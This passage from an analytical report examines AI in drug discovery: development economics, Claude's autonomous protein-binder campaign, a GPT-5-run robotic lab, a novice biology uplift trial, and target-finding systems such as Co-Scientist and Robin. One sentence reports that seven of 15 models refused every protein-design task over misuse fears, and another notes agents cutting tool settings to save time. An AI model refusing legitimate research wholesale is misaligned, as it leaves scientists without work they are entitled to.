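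Liu nevertheless wants his company to take more "shots on goal". If each Phase II programme has a 30% chance of success, ten independent programmes have only a 2.8% chance of all failing. Running ten could keep a company in business, though it doesn't reduce the average cost of an approval. This works only if the programmes are independent. Ten drugs aimed at the same wrong target will all fail, and cheap design tools make it easy to produce ten drugs for one target.

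Roland and colleagues criticise the way many companies pursue this strategy. Early-stage research teams often have targets for how many projects they must advance, which gives them a reason to advance weak ones. The failures then happen later, in another department and at much greater expense.

Cheap candidates would be far more useful with a good way of choosing between them. Suppose the company made 173 candidates and an AI rejected 73 that were going to fail. The company could then get nearly 14 approvals from the 100 candidates it took into Phase I. If discovery also cost half as much, each approval would cost about $850 million, almost as little as with the full Phase II improvement. But the AI would have to predict which drugs help patients, and that is the hardest part because most laboratory models are poor at predicting how drugs will work in people.

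### What better health is worth

So far, this report has counted all drug approvals as equally valuable. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel instead estimated the value of better health itself. They found that a permanent 1% fall in American cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion.

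Estimates like these start from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, which economists often infer from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. If 1,000 people would each give up $6,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one death on average. Murphy and Topel applied this reasoning to the years of life that people of different ages would gain, and gave less weight to gains further in the future. The result depends heavily on these choices and doesn't subtract the cost of developing the treatments or giving them to patients.

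Even so, that figure is very large compared with the cost of research. Sertkaya and colleagues put the full cost of an approved cancer drug at about $1.2 billion. If it took 100 new drugs to reduce cancer deaths by 1%, the health gained would be worth roughly four times the cost of developing them. AI that only modestly improved the odds of success could therefore be very valuable to society.

Drug companies keep only part of this value. Their patents expire, insurers and governments bargain over prices, and competitors bring out similar drugs. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation 2014* (2014) put the projected return on large companies' late-stage drugs at 10.1% in 2010 and 5.5% in 2014. The 2025 figure, 7.0%, was still below the 11% cost of capital that Paul and colleagues assumed. Private returns can also overstate a drug's benefit, since a near copy of a successful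 drug may earn billions while improving health little.

Prices also influence which patients benefit. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) describes how research money goes to cancer and immune diseases, where drugs sell for high prices, while many infectious diseases have trouble attracting funding. Cheaper discovery would probably help most with those neglected diseases, because a drug that will never earn much has to be cheap to develop, but someone would still have to pay for the trials.

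### What AI companies could earn

An AI company that only sells tools to drug makers can't charge more than the tools are worth to them. At 50 approvals a year, halving discovery costs would save the industry about $8 billion a year in the example's 2008 dollars, or around $12 billion at today's prices. The Phase II improvement would save about $28 billion. AI companies would receive only part of these savings and would split that part among themselves. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so savings on drug research would cover little of it. To earn much more, an AI company would need a stake in the drugs themselves, and it would then share the losses when they failed.

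Competition may also reduce what companies can charge for finding molecules. Liu reports that the typical number of drugs in development per target has risen from two or three to seven or eight in two decades, and that more than 100 programmes in 2025 were aimed at GLP-1, the target of the new obesity drugs. When many companies can make a plausible molecule for the same target, each molecule is worth less. Liu says the prices of drugs that haven't reached Phase II have been falling for ten years, though his company buys such drugs and benefits from low prices. Santoro, who has no such stake, also expects competition to reduce the returns on molecule design.

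A company buying a drug before human trials often pays tens of millions of dollars up front. After strong Phase II results, the price can be hundreds of millions or billions. Liu calculates that a hypothetical drug with peak sales of $1 billion a year quadruples in value between the end of Phase I and the end of Phase II. Most of that increase comes from the drug's higher chance of approval. If 29% of drugs pass Phase II, passing it makes approval about three and a half times as likely.

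Patients lose nothing when early drug candidates get cheaper, and a charity or university might be able to afford one. But investors who paid for a molecule-design company expecting its molecules to stay scarce could lose a lot of money, even if the technology works as promised.

### Why companies underfund better disease models

A better laboratory model for predicting Phase II results would also help a company's rivals, so each company has less incentive to spend heavily on developing one, even if better results are worth so much.

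Suppose ten companies are working on the same disease, and a better model would save each of them $100 million. Building the model and proving that it predicts results in patients would cost $300 million. Together the companies would save $1 billion, but any one of them would lose $200 million by paying for the model alone, so each would rather wait for another to do it.

The company would struggle to keep the model secret, because validating it takes results from many drugs, and competitors hold most of those results. A regulator would also want to see the evidence before accepting a measurement from the model in place of a longer trial.

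An AI company that supplies the whole industry may have a better reason to pay. It could charge all ten companies $50 million each, recover its $300 million and still leave every customer better off. But it would have to convince customers that the model works. Shaywitz warns that two AI models can score almost the same on a standard test while one is much better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting bad ones. A customer can't tell from the overall score which model would improve its decisions.

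### How much investors have spent

Estimates of how much money has gone into AI drug development differ mainly because they count different things. Primack and Rychlewski cite a figure from the data company PitchBook of more than $40 billion in venture capital (private investment in young companies) for AI biopharma this decade. Totals of $60 billion and $70 billion also circulate. A total can easily grow that much if it starts earlier or includes share sales on the stock market, money from drug companies' partnerships and the research budgets of large firms. Partnership announcements are especially easy to misread because the advertised sum usually includes payments that are due only if a drug succeeds.

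*The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) calls AI drug development an $18 billion industry and reports that venture funding was drying up in 2025. The $18 billion is the size of the industry, so it doesn't contradict the $40 billion that investors have put in over several years.

An approval in the worked example costs $1.2 billion before the cost of capital, or about $1.8 billion at today's prices. At that rate, the $40 billion that investors put in after 2020 would pay for a little over 20 approved drugs, which is a rough benchmark for ordinary performance. Because development takes about 12 years, most of those approvals would come in the 2030s even if AI made no difference.

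## What general models have done in molecule design and laboratory work

Frontier models' best laboratory results so far have been in designing protein binders. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which two of its models designed proteins to bind 16 targets. Outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives the technical account.

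### The binder campaign

The designs were miniproteins, single chains of 50 to 120 amino acids that do not exist in nature. Designers today use three kinds of specialised model to make one. The first generates a shape that would fit against a patch of the target, called the epitope. The second picks amino acids that should fold into that shape. The third predicts how the protein and the target would sit together and gives a confidence score, which helps the designer decide which of many thousands of candidates to make. The designer also has to choose the epitope and get a lot of awkward software to run.

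Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, gave this job to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with a prompt of about 16,000 words. Roughly a third of the prompt contained what an expert knows about such a campaign: its stages, the tools for each stage, and a design-ranking score that Anthropic had already checked against 3,532 published designs. The rest was instructions for running a long job, such as how to spread a computing budget over two days and how to check the work of sub-agents (copies of the model that do part of the task).

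The prompt named the targets but included no epitopes, shapes or sequences. Claude read about each target, chose the epitopes, installed and ran the open-source tools, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. People approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions but gave no scientific advice. Ten generators, including RFdiffusion, BoltzGen and PXDesign, contributed designs. Versions of ProteinMPNN generated most of the sequences, and ESMFold2 and Protenix supplied the scores.

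Anthropic sent the designs to Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California. The laboratories received the sequences in shuffled order, without being told which model had produced them or how Claude had ranked them, and neither saw the other's data. Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and passed the target over it at five concentrations. Twist grew the designs in human cells and ran its own version of the test. Twist measured 1,260 designs in less than three weeks, according to its report *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*.

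One target clumped together during the tests, which left 15 targets and 1,320 designs. Of these designs, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic wrote the rule for combining the two laboratories' results after both had reported, so it could have chosen one that made the results look better. The choice of rule made little difference, because Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders.

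| Campaign | Time and computing budget | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 14 targets at once | 48 hours, $50,000 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, 14 targets at once | 48 hours, $50,000 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours and $10,000 per target | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, two targets, one at a time | 24 hours and $10,000 per target | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

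Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives a range of 22% to 35%, which leaves out the last row. That row covers only two targets, so it is a poor guide to Opus in general. According to the same post, each 14-target run could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and each single-target run up to 2,500 hours. Mythos Preview therefore had 2.8 times as much computing per target in its single-target runs, and it is impossible to tell whether the better hit rate came from the focus on one target or from the extra computing. If each run spent its whole budget, computing cost about $480 per binder in Mythos Preview's 14-target run and $950 in its single-target runs.

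Whether a design bound depended far more on the target than on the model. On TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound. None of 90 bound the bacterial maltose-binding protein, and three of 90 bound BBF-14, an artificial protein used as a test case. The confidence scores barely predicted these failures.

The oddest result was for TNFα, a protein that drives inflammation and for which several earlier design efforts had found no binders. Twelve of Opus 4.8's 90 designs bound to it, but none of the 60 from Mythos Preview did, even though Mythos Preview is generally the stronger model. The 12 binders are variations on only four basic shapes, and each campaign ran only once, so Opus 4.8's success may have been luck.

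### What to compare the hit rate with

Anthropic describes a hit rate of 10–15% as typical for protein design today. According to a footnote, it calculated this from the overall hit rates on Proteinbase, a public database that includes the results of Adaptyv's design competitions. The figure averages results across many targets, methods and levels of skill. Hit rates in Anthropic's own campaign ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the target, so a database average can't show how well other designers would have done on the same 15 targets.

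Adaptyv had run competitions on six of the targets, which allows a closer comparison. With the targets weighted equally, an average of 11% of the competition designs bound, compared with 28% of Claude's. Claude was clearly ahead on four targets. The difference on the other two could be chance, although Adaptyv wrote that Claude beat the competition hit rate on all six. On one of those two, an enzyme called 15-PGDH, one of Claude's 30 designs bound, compared with one of 106 in the competition. Adaptyv reports this as a success rate more than three times as high.

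The competitions drew beginners as well as experts. Claude's reading list included the published results of four of the competitions, and at least one of its main tools, ESMFold2, was released less than three months before Anthropic reported the campaign. So the comparison shows that Claude, using the tools of 2026, did better than earlier entrants whose experience varied.

The strongest single comparison concerns RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Adaptyv made the competition's winning design again and measured it alongside Claude's. Laboratories express the strength of binding as a dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied. At concentration *C* the share occupied is

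*C* / (*C* + *K*),

so a lower *K* means a tighter binder. Claude's best design had a *K* of 3.9 nanomolar and the winner 45. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the first would occupy 72% of the target and the second 18%. (The winner had measured 26 in the competition itself, so these numbers move around somewhat from one test to the next.)

In the TREM2 competition, autonomous agents and human teams worked on the same problem. thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context* reports that 12 of the agents' 35 designs were binders, compared with 25 of the human teams' 65, so the success rates were nearly the same. The human teams could also use AI agents. Shanehsazzadeh ran no matched campaign with human experts and doesn't claim that Claude's designs are better than what an expert would produce with the same tools and budget.

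Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reached a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets, up from Mythos Preview's 35%. It gives few details, and the set of targets could explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview's rate would have been 44% without TNFα, maltose-binding protein and BBF-14, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the new set included them. Anthropic also reports that Claude's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best competition designs on three targets. For one of these, a Nipah virus protein, the comparison covers only designs aimed at the same part of the protein. A competition entry aimed at a different part bound about as tightly as Claude's best design.

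### How much of the credit belongs to Claude

Human researchers can reach high hit rates with specialised models. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, used ESMFold2 to design miniproteins against five targets and reported hit rates of 36% to 88%. One of the five was EGFR, a protein involved in tumour growth, so Biohub's rate there was at least 36%. Claude, which had ESMFold2 among its tools, had a hit rate of 11% on EGFR. The two groups used different tests, and Claude used ESMFold2 mainly for scoring, but the gap is a good reason not to credit Claude alone for its result.

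Other groups besides Biohub have reported such results. A year before Anthropic's campaign, Latent Labs' *Latent-X* (2025) reported that, for every target tried, more than 90% of its small ring-shaped designs bound. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a campaign with over a million candidates for 133 targets and hit rates of up to 63.5%. Claude used Proteina-Complexa for 100 of its designs.

Anthropic's data also show that Claude mostly followed the confidence score when ranking candidate binders, as instructed, and that its departures from the score didn't help. Average precision, which rises when the true binders sit near the top of a list, was 0.48 for Claude's rankings and 0.35 for a random order. It was 0.52 for the confidence score alone when Shanehsazzadeh recalculated it afterwards. In *Natural-Language-Guided Generator-Agnostic Shortlisting for Protein Binder Design*, Lee, Yoo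 and colleagues (2026) found only a small benefit from having GPT-4o, a much older model, write the rules for combining several scores. On a measure of how many binders reached the top ten, GPT-4o's rules scored 0.589, compared with 0.571 for the best single score.

Claude had more freedom in choosing where on the target its designs should bind. On eight of the ten targets with a known natural partner, it aimed at least 91% of its designs at the site where that partner binds, which is the standard choice. RBX1 was an exception, at 14%, and was also the target where Claude beat the competition by the widest ratio. That may be a sign of good judgement, but one target is not enough to show it.

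The choice of specialised model can affect results even when the general model stays the same. In Lee, Li and colleagues' *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), the same Claude-based agent wrote the specifications for several competing design models. On computer scores, the team's own model, Prompteina, which takes instructions in plain English, did better than each competitor on at least 13 of 20 targets. The team also tested 89 designs in the laboratory against GM2A, a protein linked to a rare inherited disease, and nine bound. Nobody had previously reported a binder designed from scratch for this protein.

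Agents can also use good tools badly. The tests in *VibeProteinBench* (2026) suggest that stronger agents differ from weaker ones more in checking their work before submitting it than in picking better tools. Agents often turned down the tools' settings to save time. In about a quarter of the runs, they cut the number of steps a generator takes to refine a shape, typically from the default of 200–500 to 20–100. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, conclude that language models can make protein design much more accessible but still plan inconsistently. Seven of the 15 models they tested refused every task because the same skills could help someone do harm.

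To isolate Claude's contribution, Anthropic would need to add a campaign without a language model. A fixed script with the same computing budget would run the same seven main generators at their default settings, aim at the natural binding site where one is known, rank the designs by the same score and submit the top 30 for each target. The two laboratories would test these designs in the same batch as Claude's. If the script's hit rate were also about 27%, the specialised models and the people who wrote the prompt would deserve most of the credit. With 450 designs from each campaign, chance could produce a difference of about six percentage points, so the test would detect only a fairly large contribution.

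The script might also be cheaper to run. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) compared agents with specialised models on a related task and found that the specialised models cost almost nothing next to the agents, and that no single method was always best.

Even if the script did equally well, Claude would still have saved a lot of skilled work, because someone has to write such a script, install a dozen research programs and fix them when they break. Adaptyv estimates that designing and testing a binder for a new problem now takes a few weeks and a couple of thousand dollars, whereas not long ago it took a whole laboratory about a year. Adaptyv sells the testing, and Anthropic's budget for computing alone was higher than that. Still, a laboratory that knows its disease well but has no protein designer could now try to design a binder.

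### An automated laboratory run by GPT-5

OpenAI's best-known laboratory result concerns the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells to make a protein in a tube, with DNA as the instructions and added chemicals as fuel. Adaptyv makes its test proteins this way, so a cheaper recipe could lower the cost of testing new designs.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a fluorescent protein, software checked that the robots could carry them out, and the robots mixed them and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round. Over six months and six rounds, the system tried about 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less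 than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved both the cell extract and the DNA between the second and third rounds of learning from data. At about the same time, the team gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Performance then jumped, and nobody can tell which change caused it. The $698 figure comes from the paper on the old recipe, and Smith and colleagues didn't report making that recipe with their own improved extract, which would have been the fairest comparison.

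Cell extract and DNA account for more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. The robots added a fixed amount of each to every reaction, less than the old recipe used. If the yield had stayed the same, this alone would have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram and accounted for roughly half of the total saving. But using less extract would normally be expected to reduce the yield, so the new recipes and the better extract must have more than made up for it.

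GPT-5 contributed some chemical knowledge. Before it had seen the paper, it suggested several of the cheaper ingredients that had made the published recipe work. Only two of 480 plates it designed had a fundamental error. But according to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock, not to the model being cleverer than scientists. If Kelly is right, an ordinary optimisation program with the same robots and 36,000 attempts might have done about as well, but the team didn't try one.

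The recipe also needs more work before it is generally useful. When the team used one of the best versions to make twelve other proteins, six were made in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the saving applies to one protein in one system.

### Chemical analysis and laboratory instruments

Chemists who make a new compound have to confirm its structure and measure its purity. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one sample from a contract laboratory. Claude analyzed the compound's structure in 23 minutes and its purity in 19. Claude's purity figure was 96.4%, and the laboratory's was 96.33%.

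Claude had to work out an undocumented file format to do this. It also proposed the same follow-up check that the laboratory had run. It first reported that four signals had disappeared in that check, when only two had, and then corrected itself.

The time saved depends on what the 23 minutes replace. Anthropic says this analysis typically takes a chemist half an hour to an hour per sample. The contract laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for the structural data, but its finished report came four days after the first measurement, mostly because samples sit in a queue. An AI that starts at once could remove much of that delay. One routine sample isn't enough to show how often the AI would make a mistake that a chemist wouldn't.

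Models have also begun to operate instruments directly. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a common standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run dose-response measurements about three times as fast as before. At the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs until researchers explained the problem.

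### A randomised trial with beginners

The results described so far come mostly from companies with something to sell, and none has a randomised control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, without a teacher. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

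Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

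Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That is still a modest effect for models that did so well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

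Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people misuse biology, so they withheld the help that a new member of a drug laboratory would get from coworkers. The models they tested are also more than a year old. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a trained chemist could do with a model from late 2026, but it does show that a high score on a written test can overstate how useful a model is in the laboratory.

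### Why results came here first

These tasks largely meet Shaywitz's conditions for AI to do well, above all fast and cheap feedback, and none had to wait for a trial in patients. A computer can score thousands of protein designs in a day, and laboratory tests can show within weeks which of a thousand bind. Ginkgo's reactions usually ran for 20 hours before a machine measured the glow. The chemical analysis could be checked against a known answer.

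The feedback in protein design is still less exact than in mathematics. The two laboratories disagreed about 11% of the designs they both measured, partly because their tests worked differently. The computer scores are weaker evidence than the laboratory tests, as the failures on maltose-binding protein and BBF-14 showed. But with a hit rate of 27%, a laboratory that tests 30 designs will usually find several binders, so the scores don't have to be very good.

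Claude delivered one batch of designs per target and never saw the laboratory results. Adaptyv wants agents to learn from each batch before designing the next, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. That could raise hit rates further on targets where the first batch yields at least a few weak binders.

### From a binder to a medicine

Anthropic's campaign measured only binding. Nobody tested whether the 354 binders switch their targets on or off, or determined the structure of one attached to its target. Adaptyv calls them "not real therapeutics". The next steps it lists are to make a stable version that can be manufactured, show that it has the intended effect in living cells, repeat this in more realistic models of human tissue, and then establish that it is safe and works in the body. Anthropic acknowledges that miniproteins are also an unusual kind of drug.

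Biohub also tested whether its binders for PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to hold off the immune system, had effects beyond binding. In the laboratory, they restored signalling in immune cells, as approved drugs aimed at the same pathway do. In *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues observe that most evaluations of designed proteins focus on how tightly they bind. Their competition tested binders as parts of engineered immune cells that attack cancer.

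Among Claude's binders that the laboratories could check, 154 of 179 also bound the macaque version of their target and 130 of 233 bound the mouse version. This would help in animal tests, because a company can learn little from testing a drug in an animal if the drug does not bind that animal's version of the target.

In the worked example of a typical drug company, finding a molecule that acts on the target accounts for only 3% of the cost of an approval, so improving this step has limited economic value. Choosing the best versions of the molecule and improving them costs eight times as much. Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which would be worth more if those parts include the improvement work. Cheaper protein synthesis and faster chemical analysis help with the same early stages by lowering the cost of each round of making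 and testing a molecule.

All the binder targets came from a list people had chosen, and most were already well studied. For example, five approved biological drugs block TNFα. A new TNFα binder would have to improve on them in some way that matters to patients, such as working for people the existing drugs don't help, and a company would need clinical trials to find out whether it does.

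## What general models have done in finding targets and treatments

Koller and other sceptics think choosing a target is harder than designing a molecule for it, which was Claude's task in the binder campaign. Several groups have now asked general models which mechanism to attack, or which existing drug might treat a disease. The two best-known systems are Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the independent research laboratory FutureHouse. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026, but the systems run on models from around early 2025. Co-Scientist uses Gemini 2.0, and Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026).

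### From a question to a ranked list

Computers were testing their own hypotheses before language models existed. *The more you automate, the less you see* cites an early example, the "Robot Scientist" of King and colleagues, which worked out what certain yeast genes do. The newer systems start from published papers and can work on almost any question a scientist types in.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how several copies of Gemini divide the work. One searches for papers and drafts hypotheses. A second reviews each draft as a journal referee would. A third compares hypotheses in pairs, staging a debate and picking a winner. A fourth combines or simplifies the winners, and the new versions go back to the third for comparison. Other copies group near-duplicates and pass on recurring criticisms. The scientist gets a ranked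 list with suggested experiments and can steer the next round with comments. Robin also analyses the laboratory results itself before it proposes more drugs.

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess players use. In the standard version, a hypothesis rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three debates in four. The best ratings kept rising as the system spent more computing time. But Gemini decides who wins, so the rise shows only that Gemini prefers the later ideas. Biomedical experts also ranked the answers of four AI systems to 11 questions of their own. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and the average across all four has to be 2.5. That is a narrow lead.

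Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it misses work behind paywalls and most negative results. It may therefore recommend an idea that some company tried and dropped without publicizing it.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) criticises Co-Scientist for taking experiments from the literature without calculating which experiment would best distinguish between competing explanations. If two accounts of a disease both predict that a drug will slow the cells, a researcher who sees the cells slow down can't tell which account is right.

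### Leukaemia drugs

Google first tested Co-Scientist by having it look for new uses for old drugs. The team gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five to test in the laboratory, where three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells.

The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. It halved growth at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and it took far more to do the same in the non-leukaemia control cells. But a Phase II trial had already tested binimetinib in leukaemia patients who had relapsed or resistant disease with a particular kind of mutation, and it did little for them. Co-Scientist suggested using the drug in newly diagnosed patients instead. It might work better in them, but an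 experiment on cells can't show that.

The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to halve the growth of each cell line.

| Cell line | KIRA6 needed, nanomolar |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
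| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that the control cells needed 18 times as much KIRA6 as KG-1a. But HL-60 needed about five times as much as the control cells, and MOLM-13 about ten times as much, so a dose strong enough for those leukaemias would affect the control cells even more. At best, KIRA6 looks promising for one kind of leukaemia.

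Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Two were synergistic in both cell lines tested, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict.

In all, four of the eight single drugs worked. That hit rate is hard to judge because many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, and the team didn't test drugs picked at random from the same list or drugs oncologists chose without the system. The oncologists also did some of the selecting, so they deserve part of the credit.

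### Liver scarring and bacterial genes

The liver experiment comes closer to what Koller asks for, because Co-Scientist had to propose targets, in this case proteins that switch genes on or off and thereby contribute to fibrosis, the scarring that can end in liver failure. Experts chose three of the top-ranked targets, and the team tested drugs against them on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which is already approved for a cancer. Human organoids avoid some of the problems with mice, but a patient's liver scars over years, and nobody has yet shown that the same drugs would help patients.

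The third test was about bacterial genetics rather than a drug. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how one family of mobile DNA gets into so many species of bacteria. These pieces of DNA can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They build their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the Imperial team's finding that the DNA uses tails from many different phages. The two days aren't directly comparable with the time the team spent, because the team also did the experiments that showed the idea was true.

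### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse gave the Robin system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The system reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). It chose the failure of cells at the back of the eye to swallow debris from the light-sensing cells next to them. A drug that increased this swallowing might slow the disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs.

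Researchers tested five drugs from the top of the list. One, Y-27632, increased uptake. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected, and its analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. In a second round of ten drugs, the best performer was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that FutureHouse built Robin, did this research and submitted the paper in two and a half months.

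In the first version of the paper, Robin calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold. Human analysts got 1.75-fold from the same data. The result depends on which of the instrument's signals an analyst counts as single living cells, but a fourfold disagreement is large. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account of the later version, gives 1.89-fold for Robin's analysis, close to the human figure. Robin had recommended feeding the cells real debris from light-sensing cells, but Ghareeb and colleagues used fluorescent beads, which they already had, so the experiment showed that the cells swallowed more beads.

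The *Nature* version adds tests in cells taken more directly from human eyes, and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' internal clock. Rodriques and colleagues say nobody had proposed KL001 for this disease or given it to people.

Ripasudil would also have to reach the back of the eye, and doctors currently use it for conditions at the front. *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases*, a review of scarring in the retina, describes getting such small molecules to the back of the eye and keeping them there as a continuing difficulty. Blocking ROCK does have some independent support. In *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, ripasudil reduced the activity of scarring genes in the same type of eye cell. But that experiment was about scar tissue under the retina, so it doesn't replicate Robin's result about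 uptake.

### Kosmos

Some of the same people built Kosmos. A scientist gives it a question and a dataset, and it alternates between analyzing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It runs no laboratory experiments. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers.

They asked experts to check 102 statements from three of its reports, and the experts could confirm 79.4% of them. The rate was 85.5% for statements about the data and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations, which combine the two. These percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretations, 11 of them confirmed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. Still, interpretation matters most for choosing a target, because somebody has to get from "this gene is more active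 in patients" to "blocking it would help".

Outside scientists estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues estimated 4.1 months, assuming that a person needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. That is a fair count of the labour, but a good scientist might have skipped most of the 1,500 papers included in it.

In one run, Kosmos looked for proteins that influence scarring of the heart muscle. It used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment, and picked out SOD2 as a protein that probably protects the heart. People who analysed the same data by hand also picked out SOD2, and 31 of the 32 proteins on the two lists were the same, although the team had told Kosmos which software to use. Kosmos's statistics were sound, but its account of the mechanism was doubtful. It proposed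 that one DNA variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory molecule attaches, and current databases show no such site there.

### Making tumours visible

In October 2025 Google and Yale announced a result from C2S-Scale, a model they had developed together. The model builds on Gemma, Google's family of open language models (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025, *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*). Rizvi, Levine and colleagues trained it on the gene activity of single cells, written out as text (2025, *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*). It therefore falls between a general language model and a specialised one, so its successes are only weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT.

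Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few protein fragments for immune cells to recognise. Interferon, a signalling protein, increases this display. Researchers used the AI model C2S-Scale to look for a drug that would increase it further, but only where a little interferon was already present. The model selected silmitasertib, an existing drug. In laboratory tests at Yale, silmitasertib combined with low-dose interferon increased the display by about 50%, DHInsights (2025) reported. The experiment used human neuroendocrine cells, according to MedPath's *Google DeepMind's AI Model Discovers Novel Cancer Immunotherapy Approach Through Cell-Level Analysis*.

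A conditional prediction like this is harder to get right by luck than a prediction that a drug will kill cells. But the laboratory measured how cells display fragments, and a tumour that is easier for the immune system to detect may still survive. No results in animals or patients seem to have followed by late 2026.

### Newer work

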